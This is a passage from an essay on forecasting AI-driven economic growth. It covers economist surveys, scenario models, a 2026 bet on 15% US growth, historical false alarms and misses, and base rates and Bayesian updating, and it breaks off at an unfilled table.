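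But the economists did take the scenario into account. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the share of blue-collar jobs to fall from 13% to 8%, which makes sense only if robots become very capable. Karger and colleagues had told respondents that the scenario described what AI would be able to do rather than how widely it would be adopted, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use. An economist who took the description literally could therefore still predict slow growth.

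Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have interpreted the scenario differently, but think this mattered little. In written explanations, respondents who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues describe this change as consistent, but it is also the one that reduces growth most, because physical work then becomes the bottleneck. The survey website also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards those rates.

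The 3.5% is best read as a forecast for a world with excellent AI software, weaker robots and slow adoption. We can infer little from it about what economists would expect if machines did most of the work. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, came closer to taking the scenario literally. They expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh everything that might slow growth, and some doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure, or that the United States would still exist.

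### Whether 2030 will look like 2026

Expectations about AI have changed since that survey. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, though its economic forecasts hardly differed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey that began in April, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster put the same odds on this happening by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

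*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis 2026) reports the institute's spring survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. About four in five people in each group expected life in late 2030 to differ little from life in 2026. This is weaker evidence about the growth they expect than it seems, because an economy growing at 5% a year would be about a quarter larger after four and a half years, yet most streets, offices and kitchens might look much the same.

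EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) contrasts the result with a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. EconoTimes' earlier *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) describes the $44 trillion figure as the projection of an internal AI model. The figure matches the most extreme of three scenarios in a public economic model, whose creators say the scenarios are not predictions.

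### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The model comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute. (The Jones here is Charles Jones.) It covers the United States up to January 2030. The central calculation is close to Acemoglu's:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

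| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
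| GDP in 2030 (trillions of 2025 dollars) | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The formula uses the logarithm of the gain per task, which is 0.8 in the extreme scenario. With labour's share at 60%, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or a productivity gain of about 14%. The full model gives 13%. GDP rises by more than twice as much because higher returns attract investment, which makes the capital stock 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

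Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30% by January 2030, a 21-fold rise that requires doubling roughly every nine and a half months. The substantial scenario requires a rise of about ninefold and the modest one about threefold. Nearly all the difference in output between the scenarios comes after 2027, but Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing.

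Nearly all of the 15% growth in this model comes from machines taking over office work. AI adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas even in the extreme scenario, because new ideas do not lead to further automation in the model and physical tasks still limit research. The model also leaves out recessions, weak demand, catastrophes and advances in robotics. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated what the data already show, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

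Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use in 2030 and put the answers into the model. The median answers produce a result close to the substantial scenario, and Anthropic says about 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme one.

When asked directly about growth, the public in Karger and colleagues' survey predicted 2.4% a year, whereas growth in the substantial scenario averages about 3.4% a year from 2024 to the start of 2030. People seem to expect more from AI when asked what it will do than when asked how it will affect the economy. Either they allow for obstacles that the model leaves out, or they don't connect the two questions. The 3.4% is also close to what economists predicted for the late 2020s if AI progresses rapidly, although AI does only 12% of all work in the substantial scenario.

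### The bet on 15% growth

Forecasters in a survey lose nothing by being wrong, but in August 2026 five people agreed to a bet in which one side would lose a good deal. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The bet began with a proposal from Moll on the social network X.

The fast-growth side wins if real US GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. At the long-run rate of 1.7% a year, a 15% rise takes more than eight years. William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each against $100,000 each from Andrew Ho. The stakes total $60,000 on one side and $240,000 on the other.

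Two clauses rule out wins on a technicality. The first excludes recoveries from a slump. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and recovered to 101 the next year, it would have grown by 19%, but the fast-growth side would not win because output would be only 1% above its earlier peak. Under the second, only human beings count as population, even if official statistics start to include AI systems. All payments rise with consumer prices. Nobody has deposited any money, so payment depends on the losers' honour.

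The fast-growth side would win the bet by 2030 in only one of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, the extreme one, and only narrowly. That scenario's 15.4% growth rate is continuously compounded, which equals about 16.6% over a full year, or a little over 16% per person. A single year at that pace would be enough, so the fast-growth side could win because of a temporary burst of growth, even without a transition or a rate anywhere near 30%.

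Each dollar from the fast-growth side wins four if growth passes 15% and is lost otherwise. If p is the probability of winning, the bet breaks even when

4p = 1 − p

which gives p = 20%. Someone who cares only about the expected number of dollars should take the fast-growth side above 20% and the other side below it.

### Why the odds are not a probability

The 20% is the probability implied by the odds both sides accepted, and neither side has to believe it. Moll doubts that growth will reach even 10%. If he put his chance of losing at 2%, his expected gain would be about $9,000, and he would have no reason to offer longer odds to people who would accept these. Likewise, MacAskill could put Moll's chance of losing at 40% and still accept the same odds.

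The payment dates slightly lower the break-even probability, because the fast-growth side could collect as soon as the growth happens but would not have to pay until early 2034. If that side won in 2031 and money could earn 5% a year after inflation, the probability would fall to about 18%.

The value of money after a boom matters more. If everyone is much richer, an extra $40,000 makes less difference to anyone's life. Let v be the value of a dollar after a boom, compared with a dollar if no boom comes. The break-even probability becomes

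p = 1 / (1 + 4v)

| Value of a dollar after a boom (v) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If the bet settled when Americans were a third to a half richer than they would otherwise have been, the break-even probability would be 25 to 27%. It would be higher still for bettors who expected growth to continue, because they would expect to be even richer soon afterwards. For the same reason, a sceptic who would be paying out of a much larger income can reasonably offer four to one even if he thinks the chance of losing is above 20%.

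MacAskill's winnings would go to charities that work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, and the effect could be reversed for them. If money for AI safety were most useful just as AI transformed the economy, v would be above 1 and the break-even probability below 20%. But if the important decisions had already been made by then, the money would be worth very little.

The five bettors also volunteered, so they are not a representative sample of informed opinion. People whose estimate is close to 20% have little reason to bet at these odds, and one man supplied $200,000 of the $240,000. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but treats the bet as evidence of real disagreement rather than bluster. That is fair, because the bet shows that some well-informed people take 15% growth by 2033 seriously enough to risk five-figure sums, and that others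 are confident enough that it won't happen to risk four times as much.

### Barnett's bets with Sanders and Caplan

Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to raise growth dramatically, made two similar bets in 2023. *Explosive Growth Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, gives the terms of both.

| | August 2026 bet | Barnett and Sanders | Barnett and Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth means | US output per person 15% above its peak | World output or energy use 30% above its peak | World output 30% above its peak |
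| Deadline | End of 2033 | Start of 2043 | Start of 2043 |
| Stakes | $60,000 against $240,000 | $1,000 against $4,000 | $500 against $2,000 |
| Stakes keep pace with | Consumer prices | US shares | US shares |

All three bets have four-to-one odds, but on different events. Barnett needs explosive growth across the whole world, which is much more demanding than 15% growth in one rich country, though he has nine more years. Someone could sensibly take the fast-growth side in one bet and the sceptical side in the other. Barnett could also win his bet with Ted Sanders through its energy condition, even if statisticians failed to record a boom in GDP.

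Barnett and his opponents tied their stakes to share prices because, as Caplan explains, $2,000 will be a trivial sum by 2043 if Barnett is right. Each man's stake will be whatever his original sum would be worth if he had put it into an index fund of large American companies in July 2023. If share prices rise as much as incomes in a boom, the larger payout makes up for the lower value of each dollar, and the break-even probability returns to about 20%. If profits grow faster than incomes, as they do when machines replace workers, the break-even probability falls below 20%. The 2026 bet's consumer-price indexing doesn't correct for the lower value of each dollar in this way, because it protects only what the money can buy.

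Caplan thinks that bottlenecks, especially political ones such as building permits, will prevent the boom, and he asks how world output could more than double in a year. The bet requires a rise of only 30%, so he is arguing against a stronger claim than the one he bet against. He also admits that Barnett will probably win an earlier bet between them about AI, but he can be wrong about how quickly AI improves and still be right about growth, as can the economists in the survey.

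## Earlier claims of a new economic era, and transitions nobody announced

The bets on explosive growth run until the 2030s and 2040s, but anyone can already check older forecasts against what happened. Some forecasters announced new eras that never came, while others, including some of the greatest economists, missed real ones.

### The automation alarm of 1964

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics and activists, declared that "a new era of production has begun", as different from industry as industry had been from farming. It said computers and self-regulating machines would supply almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. People use much the same terms about AI today.

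The committee had figures to support its claim. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than its historical or postwar average, yet unemployment had not fallen below 5.5% in the 1960s. Of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 through its own efforts. Some machines cost a third of the yearly wage of the worker they replaced, so they paid for themselves in four months. If such machines could have done every job, the simple model of machine labour, with a saving rate of 25%, would give growth of 70% a year. But the committee was describing the best cases, and most jobs had no such machine.

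Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, when, as The New York Review of Books pointed out, the economy was already booming. The commission concluded in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that technical progress had sped up in recent decades, but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely in the next ten years. Output per hour had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of World War II and by 3.2% a year since 1947. Three years of growth at 3.5% instead of 3.2% would raise output per hour only about 1% above the postwar trend.

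The commission blamed unemployment on weak demand. Output had grown 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, while productivity and the labour force were growing faster than usual. The government cut taxes from early 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War later added to demand. Unemployment fell from about 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% in February 1966, according to Taylor (2014). If machines had made these workers unemployable, extra spending could not have put them back to work so quickly.

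The committee expected productivity growth to keep rising, but it roughly halved after the early 1970s, to about 1.5% a year, and stayed low until the mid-1990s. The commission was right that no leap was coming, but it had thought the pace of technical change might increase further, so it missed the slowdown too. It also admitted it could not tell whether the computer, nuclear power and molecular biology were more revolutionary than the telephone, electric power and bacteriology had been.

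### Japan as the next superstate

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* in 1970. In the extracts in NZPA-Reuter's *Japan foreseen as No. 1 Power*, he wrote that the Japanese had in effect "discovered or developed an ability to grow" at a rate no one else was likely to match, and might have the world's largest economy by about the end of the century. According to Aliber (2002), in *Japan — The First Superstate?*, Kahn predicted that output would double by 1975 and again by 1980, and that growth would average 9% a year until 2000. Abegglen (1970), in *The Economic Growth of Japan*, similarly wrote that Japan would become the most affluent nation by the end of the century if trends continued.

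Krugman (1994), in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, reports that Japan grew by 8.9% a year from 1963 to 1973, against 3.9% in the United States. At those rates Japan would have overtaken America in income per person by 1985 and in total output by 1998. But from 1973 to 1992 Japan grew by about 3.7% a year, which doubled its output. Growth of 9% a year would have multiplied it by five. In 1992 Japan's income per person was 83% of the American level, and its total output was 42%.

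Kahn treated mostly catch-up growth as a permanent ability. By 1973 Japanese income per person had reached 55% of the American level, and each further gain left less to copy. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) finds that Japan was slowing well before its financial crisis, and that a bubble from about 1985 hid the slowdown. A strong yen hid it for longer. Bloomberg Opinion's *China Could Outrun the U.S. Next Year. Or Never* cites a 1995 newspaper article that put Japan only months away from matching American GDP. Anyone who judged Kahn's forecast that year at market exchange rates would have thought it nearly right.

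A similar forecast had come true ten years earlier. In 1960 the Japanese prime minister, Hayato Ikeda, said that national output would double by 1970, which required growth of 7.2% a year. Howard (2012) writes that many people were sceptical, but output doubled and went on to triple. Japan was further behind the United States in 1960, so fast growth had more room to continue. But the gap was still wide in 1970, and Kahn could not have predicted from its size alone when the slowdown would begin.

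Data on many countries give a better idea of how long fast growth lasts. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compares growth in income per person across decades, with up to 142 countries in each comparison. Growth in one decade accounts for only 6 to 13% of the variation in growth in the next. A country that grew one percentage point faster than average in the 1960s grew, on average, about 0.4 points faster than average in the 1970s. Krugman's figures put Japan's growth per person at 7.7% a year up to 1973. If average growth was 2%, this rule predicts about 4.2% a year for the following decade. Japan grew 3% a year from 1973 to 1992, so the prediction was too high but far closer than Kahn's. In 1960, however, the same rule would have led a forecaster to predict wrongly that Ikeda would miss his target.

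### The new economy of the 1990s

In the late 1990s many American investors and commentators said that computers and the internet had created a "new economy" that could grow faster without inflation and perhaps without recessions. They had better evidence than the committee of 1964, because computers had begun to raise productivity growth after the long wait that Solow had joked about.

Technology shares then collapsed. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and the United States had a recession in 2001. The crash proved that investors had paid too much, but not that the productivity gains were imaginary. Output per hour kept growing quickly for several more years. The surge faded after about a decade, which disproved the claim of a lasting change. Ten years of an extra 1.5 percentage points of annual growth had left output per hour about 16% higher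 than it would otherwise have been.

The new growth rate of nearly 3% a year had a precedent, since it was close to the American average for 1947 to 1965. Economists could have seen this in 1999, but they could not have told from that year's growth figures whether the gain was permanent.

### Industry and the stationary state

The most famous failure to foresee faster growth involved the largest acceleration of modern times. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), thought that a country would eventually have all the capital its soil, climate and location allowed it to use. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply. David Ricardo gave the most rigorous argument that growth would eventually stop in 1817. He argued that as population grows, farmers have to use poorer land, so food becomes more expensive, rents rise and profits fall, until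 nobody has a reason to invest more. He thought better machines and farming methods could delay this stationary state but not prevent it.

They failed to foresee that income per person could keep rising for two centuries, though none of them gave a date for the end of growth, and Ricardo hoped it was far off. Their theory fitted the economy they knew, but coal was already loosening the limit Ricardo's argument depended on when he wrote.

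A careful observer in 1780 had no census or national accounts. If productivity had grown by 2% per decade since 1600, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, it was about 43% higher by 1780, a change noticeable over generations but not over a career. Adam Smith noticed it, writing that England produced much more than it had in 1660, although every few years another pamphlet proclaimed the nation's decline.

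Observers in 1780 could also see James Watt's steam engines and Richard Arkwright's cotton mills. But suppose the new industries made up 1% of the economy and grew by 10% a year, while everything else grew by 1%. The whole economy would grow by 1.09% at first and by about 1.5% after twenty years. To predict a great acceleration from this, observers would have had to know that the new methods would spread from cotton and mining to most other work.

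A few people did expect great progress. In 1780 Benjamin Franklin wrote to the chemist Joseph Priestley about the power over matter that people might have in a thousand years, when farms might need less labour and produce twice as much. The French philosopher Condorcet predicted unlimited progress, and Malthus wrote his essay partly to answer him. They were right about the direction, but Franklin and Condorcet relied on faith in science and reason and said little about when or how fast incomes would rise.

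By 1821, three censuses had shown that the population of Great Britain had grown by about a third in twenty years. In the model that Bouscasse and colleagues use, with land as important as in 1760, that increase should have cut wages by about 14% if productivity stood still. Wages did not fall nearly that much, so productivity must have been rising. Historians can infer this easily now because they have assembled wage series. At the time, war, bad harvests and tariffs on grain had pushed food prices up and down for a generation, and the long spell of expensive bread seemed to confirm Ricardo. Faster productivity growth, at 5% per decade, had begun only around 1810, and after ten years productivity was just 3% above the old trend. An observer could reasonably have suspected that something had changed, but had no good way to know that it would last.

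### Stagnation, then a boom

In December 1938 the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen gave the presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (Hansen, 1939). He feared what he called secular stagnation. *Secular Stagnation* (Taylor, 2013) quotes his definition: "sick recoveries which die in their infancy and depressions which feed on themselves", leaving a core of unemployment that nothing seemed able to move. Hansen blamed slower population growth, the end of expansion into new territory and weak innovation, which left too few reasons to invest.

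Plenty of evidence from the previous decade supported Hansen. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and recovered strongly until 1937, when the economy fell back into recession (Andolfatto 2016, *Alvin Hansen's Secular Stagnation*).

The decades after the war had the fastest growth on record, with world output rising by about 5% a year in the 1960s. Hansen was wrong about population. Births recovered, and by 1966 the national commission expected the American labour force to grow by 1.9% a year. He was also wrong about innovation. In Philippon's series, the yearly additions to American productivity more than tripled after the early 1930s, so the largest improvement in the record had begun several years before Hansen spoke. Mass unemployment hid it, because idle workers and factories kept total output low even as productivity rose.

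Backhouse and Boianovsky, in *Secular stagnation*, think it is too simple to say that the postwar boom refuted Hansen. In his favour, postwar governments spent heavily, which may have made up for the private investment he expected to be missing. The Ad Hoc Committee put military and space spending alone at 10% of American output in the early 1960s. This may save Hansen's theory, but a reader who took his address as a forecast would still not have expected the boom.

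### Keynes's hundred-year forecast

John Maynard Keynes drew the opposite conclusion from the same slump. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1% a year.

Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, finds that British GDP per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, growth of about 2% a year. To pass the top of the range by 2030, it would have had to grow by nearly 2.5% a year after 2011, and it has grown much more slowly. Britain grew more slowly than most other rich countries, so some of them may end up above the range.

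Keynes reasoned from rough estimates that capital could grow by 2% a year and that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year. He also mentioned that output per head in American factories had risen by 40% between 1919 and 1925, but wisely left that figure out of his forecast. It amounts to 5.8% a year, which would multiply output per head about 270 times in a century. By his reckoning, living standards had risen fourfold since about 1700, but he did not use that average rate either. At that rate, they would less than double in the next hundred years.

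Keynes chose a growth rate roughly equal to that of the leading economies in recent generations. A century was long enough for depressions and booms to average out, and his range allowed for an error of a factor of two. The forecast held despite a world war and a large rise in population, though Keynes had assumed there would be neither when he predicted an end to economic scarcity. He was also lucky, because he gave no convincing reason why growth should continue at that rate. In Charles Jones's accounting, much of the growth came from longer schooling and a growing share of people in research, which Keynes did not predict.

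Keynes did much worse at predicting how people would use their wealth. He suggested a fifteen-hour working week, or 780 hours a year. Crafts finds that men's working hours fell by more than a quarter between 1931 and 2011 but were still far above Keynes's figure. Keynes also shared some of the decade's pessimism. O'Rourke's *Economic Impossibilities for our Grandchildren?* (2015) places him among the economists who discussed secular stagnation.

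### Hits, misses and false alarms

The table sorts the cases by what forecasters expected and what happened. The new economy appears twice because the surge was real but did not last.

| | Happened | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimed** | Keynes's rise in living standards (1930); Ikeda's doubling of Japanese output (1960); the new economy as a decade of faster growth | Von Foerster's runaway population growth (1960); the Triple Revolution (1964); Kahn's Japanese superstate (1970); the new economy as a lasting change |
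| **Not claimed** | Industrial growth (Smith, Malthus and Ricardo); the postwar boom (Hansen, 1938) | A sharp break in technical progress (the national commission, 1966) |

None of the successful claims was about a transition. Keynes expected the growth of recent generations to continue, and Ikeda expected a poorer country to catch up quickly. If the table included only changes as large as industrialisation, it would contain no successes, and all the misses would concern a single event. One event is too little evidence to show whether economists would recognise the next transition, if there is one.

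The false alarms and the misses share a fault. The Ad Hoc Committee relied on three good years, Kahn on two good decades and Hansen on one bad decade, and each treated recent experience as a new permanent condition. Pritchett and Summers make the same criticism of more recent forecasts. Among their examples are Paul Samuelson's 1961 textbook, which gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and the pessimism about Africa that preceded a run of fast growth there. Keynes extrapolated too, but from a rate the richest countries had sustained for much longer.

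It also helped to look for other explanations of the evidence. Weak demand could explain the high unemployment and rising productivity that seemed to be the work of machines in 1964, and the tax cut showed that it was the better explanation. Catching up could account for most of Japan's fast growth, which had looked like a special talent. Ricardo's case is harder, because his explanation had held for centuries and stopped working when people found a substitute for land. Asking him what would make his theory fail might still have been useful, since he knew that machinery and better farming delayed the stationary state.

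These lessons come from a few cases that people remember because they were dramatic or the forecasters were famous. Nobody has kept a list of the economists who correctly predicted ordinary growth, so the bottom right of the table is almost empty when it should be by far the fullest. Obscure writers who announced new eras are missing too, so the table cannot show what share of such claims come true.

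Sorting the cases also takes judgement. Matsusaki (1973), reviewing the French edition in *Kahn, Hermann, L'Ascension japonaise*, points out that Kahn stated his predictions as probabilities that depended on other events. Later retellings mostly drop this caution. Matsusaki also notes that one of Kahn's short-term forecasts had already failed. Kahn had expected the yen to rise in value only after a decade or two, but the United States forced Japan to raise it within about two years of the book's publication.

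## Base rates and how far a claim should move a forecast

To judge a claim that growth is about to accelerate sharply, a forecaster has to estimate how likely that was before the claim and how much the new evidence should change the estimate. History gives only a rough starting point, because the chance of such a transition in the next hundred years ranges from about 1 in 10,000 to nearly 40%, depending on how one counts.

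### Inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways to make a forecast. Someone taking the inside view works from the details of the case, as a family does when it adds up the steps of a kitchen renovation and expects to finish in six weeks. Someone taking the outside view looks at how long other families' kitchen renovations took. Kahneman and Tversky found that adding an outside view makes forecasts more accurate. According to Roodman, project managers and forecasters of current affairs have since adopted the idea.

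For world growth, the outside view can be more extreme than the inside view, though for kitchen renovations it is usually the more sobering one. Roodman describes a reasonable inside view in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less this century, because population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection, and catch-up growth ends as poorer countries close the gap with richer ones. The outside view is the long record of acceleration, which his model extends to infinity.

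Calling an argument an inside view or an outside view doesn't settle much by itself. The argument that machines will replace labour is also an inside view, so the details of the case support both sides. Hanson's eras and Roodman's curve are both outside views, but they lead to different dates.

### Centuries or doublings

To get a base rate, a forecaster has to choose a reference class and a unit in which to count the opportunities for an event. Take farming and industry as the only two transitions. People began to farm roughly 100 centuries ago, so simple division gives a chance of 2% per century. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that allows for small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

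chance next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

This gives 3/102, or about 3%.

Now count doublings of output instead. Hanson's three modes contain about 26 doublings since the first humans, so a transition has come once every 13 doublings, a chance of 7.7% for each. At 3.2% growth a century holds about four and a half doublings, and the chance of at least one transition is

1 − (1 − 2/26)^4.5 = 30%

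The table shows how other choices change the result.

| Events counted | Period | Chance in the next century, by division | By Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 20,000 centuries since the first humans | 0.01% | 0.015% |
| Farming and industry | 100 centuries | 2% | 3% |
| Industry only | 100 centuries | 1% | 2% |
| Farming and industry | 26 doublings | 30% | 38% |
| Industry only | 17 doublings since farming began | 24% | 37% |
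| Growth above 30% a year (never) | 100 centuries | 0% | 1% |
| Growth above 30% a year (never) | 26 doublings | 0% | 14% |

Counting by time makes sense if transitions have causes unrelated to the size of the economy, such as a change of climate or a lucky accident. If transitions come from people trying things, it makes sense to count by doublings, because today's much larger population tries far more things in a decade than people did in a millennium of the Stone Age.

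The historical record fits a constant chance of a transition to faster growth per doubling of world output better than a constant chance per century. Humans waited about two million years for farming and then about twelve thousand for industry. If a transition were equally likely in every century, the odds against a second wait so much shorter than the first would be more than a hundred to one. Measured in doublings, the waits are similar, with about five before farming and nine between farming and 1820 in Roodman's figures. But two waits are very little evidence, and historians chose these two events because they stood out afterwards.

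The count of doublings also includes catch-up growth, which probably brings the world no closer to a new kind of economy. If world growth slowed to 2% a year, the economy would double fewer than three times in the next century, which would lower the chance from 30% to about 21%.

Most claims concern the next decade. Counting by doublings gives about a 4% chance of a transition of any cause or size over ten years, and counting by centuries gives about 0.3%. A claim that AI will bring growth of 30% by 2036 is narrower, so it should start with a lower probability.

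One could also choose the reference class by cause and ask how earlier major technologies affected growth. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) uses the decades after 1870, when electricity, consumer goods and fast transport transformed daily life within fifty years. The post's author knew of no extreme figures for output or productivity in that period. This suggests that a technology can change almost everything people do while growth stays in single digits. The example is less relevant to machines that replace labour altogether, because electricity never did so.

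### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tries to find a starting probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the cause of a sharp acceleration most often proposed today. AGI here means a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who learns each year only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

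Laplace's rule is a poor guide here. After 64 years without success, it gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and 20% over the sixteen years to 2036. But applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

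Davidson therefore replaces the rule's fixed assumptions with four choices: when serious effort began, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. After n failures,

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

where 1/N is the chance on the first trial. The number v, which he calls virtual successes, measures how firmly one held the original estimate. If N is 100 and a hundred trials fail, the chance falls to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10.

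"Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines" uses several reference classes to estimate the chance of developing AGI in the first year of trying. In eleven cases where a scientific field achieved an ambitious goal, the median time was 75 years. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. The report's central estimate for AGI is 1 in 300, which gives even odds of success within three centuries. After 64 years without success, the yearly chance falls only to 1 in 364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

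That figure rises to 8% if a trial is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, and to 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest system, because both had been growing fast. Davidson combines these versions, allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that these results depend heavily on the choice of reference classes.

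Davidson's method also gives ancient years less weight than modern ones, weighting each year by population, by economic growth or by technical progress in the leading economies. If attempts to automate work are dated from 5000 BCE, they add nearly 7,000 years of failure, but the weighting reduces these to the equivalent of between 139 and 220 modern years. Weighting by technical progress and counting two transformative events so far, he finds a yearly chance of 1 in 130 for another. By his formula, with no such event in the seventy years since 1956, the chance for the next century is 33%. Counting doublings gives a similar figure, 30%, as expected, because both estimates rest on the same two events.

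A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking* called the approach useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. The phrase is awkward, but the number behind it can be restated as a guess about how long such projects take, which people do have opinions about. A more serious limitation is that Davidson's method deliberately ignores everything AI systems can do, which in 2026 leaves out a lot of evidence. It also gives a probability for AGI, and AGI might not produce explosive growth. The method does show that doubts about AGI by 2036 can't rest on the years of failure alone. Anyone who puts the probability well below 5% must have expected from the start that building AGI would take many centuries, or must have other evidence.

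### The burden of proof

Many people respond to forecasts of explosive growth by saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tries to work out what this reaction means. He says he shared it at first.

One version is that we are unlikely to be living at a turning point. Karnofsky gives a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity lasts as long again as it already has, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. He answers that this century is unusual even without considering AI. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about 80 more centuries. From such considerations he gets a probability of about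 1 in 1,000, which he admits is still roughly a hundred times too low to support his claim.

This objection is weaker than it looks when applied to a claim about growth. Any number of centuries can contain a transition, and two already have, even though only one can be the most important. The base rate already accounts for how improbable a transition is, so a forecaster who has used it should not lower the forecast again for the same reason.

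The other version is that income per person in the leading economies has grown at nearly the same rate for 150 years, and if AI were about to transform the economy, one might expect growth to be rising by now. Karnofsky accepts that this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. For longer-range forecasts, he replies that 150 years is a small part of a record in which growth mostly sped up. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson similarly gives more weight to the steady trend in the near future and to the long acceleration later on.

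If the chance of a transition were 30% per century, the probability of going 150 years without one would be roughly 59%, compared with 100% if there were never going to be another. The steady record therefore favours "never" over "30% a century" by less than two to one.

There are good counterarguments. Falling births broke the old feedback loop, so the long record may describe an economy that no longer exists. Karnofsky concedes on Cold Takes that his case would be somewhat weaker if history were a series of separate growth modes. In the debate published by Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu calls acceleration on this scale "something of a historical norm", while his opponent warns that a model becomes less trustworthy the further it is applied from the conditions it was built to explain. An essay titled *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"* objects that his claims are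 vague and seem to shift. That criticism has some force, because nobody can assign a base rate to "most important". A bet on 15% growth by 2033 is harder to reinterpret later.

Karnofsky finally argues that a habit of rejecting every wild claim would mislead people who actually live at a turning point. He is right, but the same habit would serve people well in nearly every other century. Forecasters can avoid this dilemma by giving such claims a low starting probability instead of rejecting them outright, because enough evidence can raise that probability.

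### How much three kinds of evidence are worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the claim is that a transition will begin by the end of 2036. A starting probability of 4% gives odds of 1 to 24. The percentages in the table are illustrative judgements. The last two columns show the resulting forecasts for people who started at 4%, by counting doublings, and at 0.3%, by counting centuries.

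| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | 4% becomes | 0.3% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
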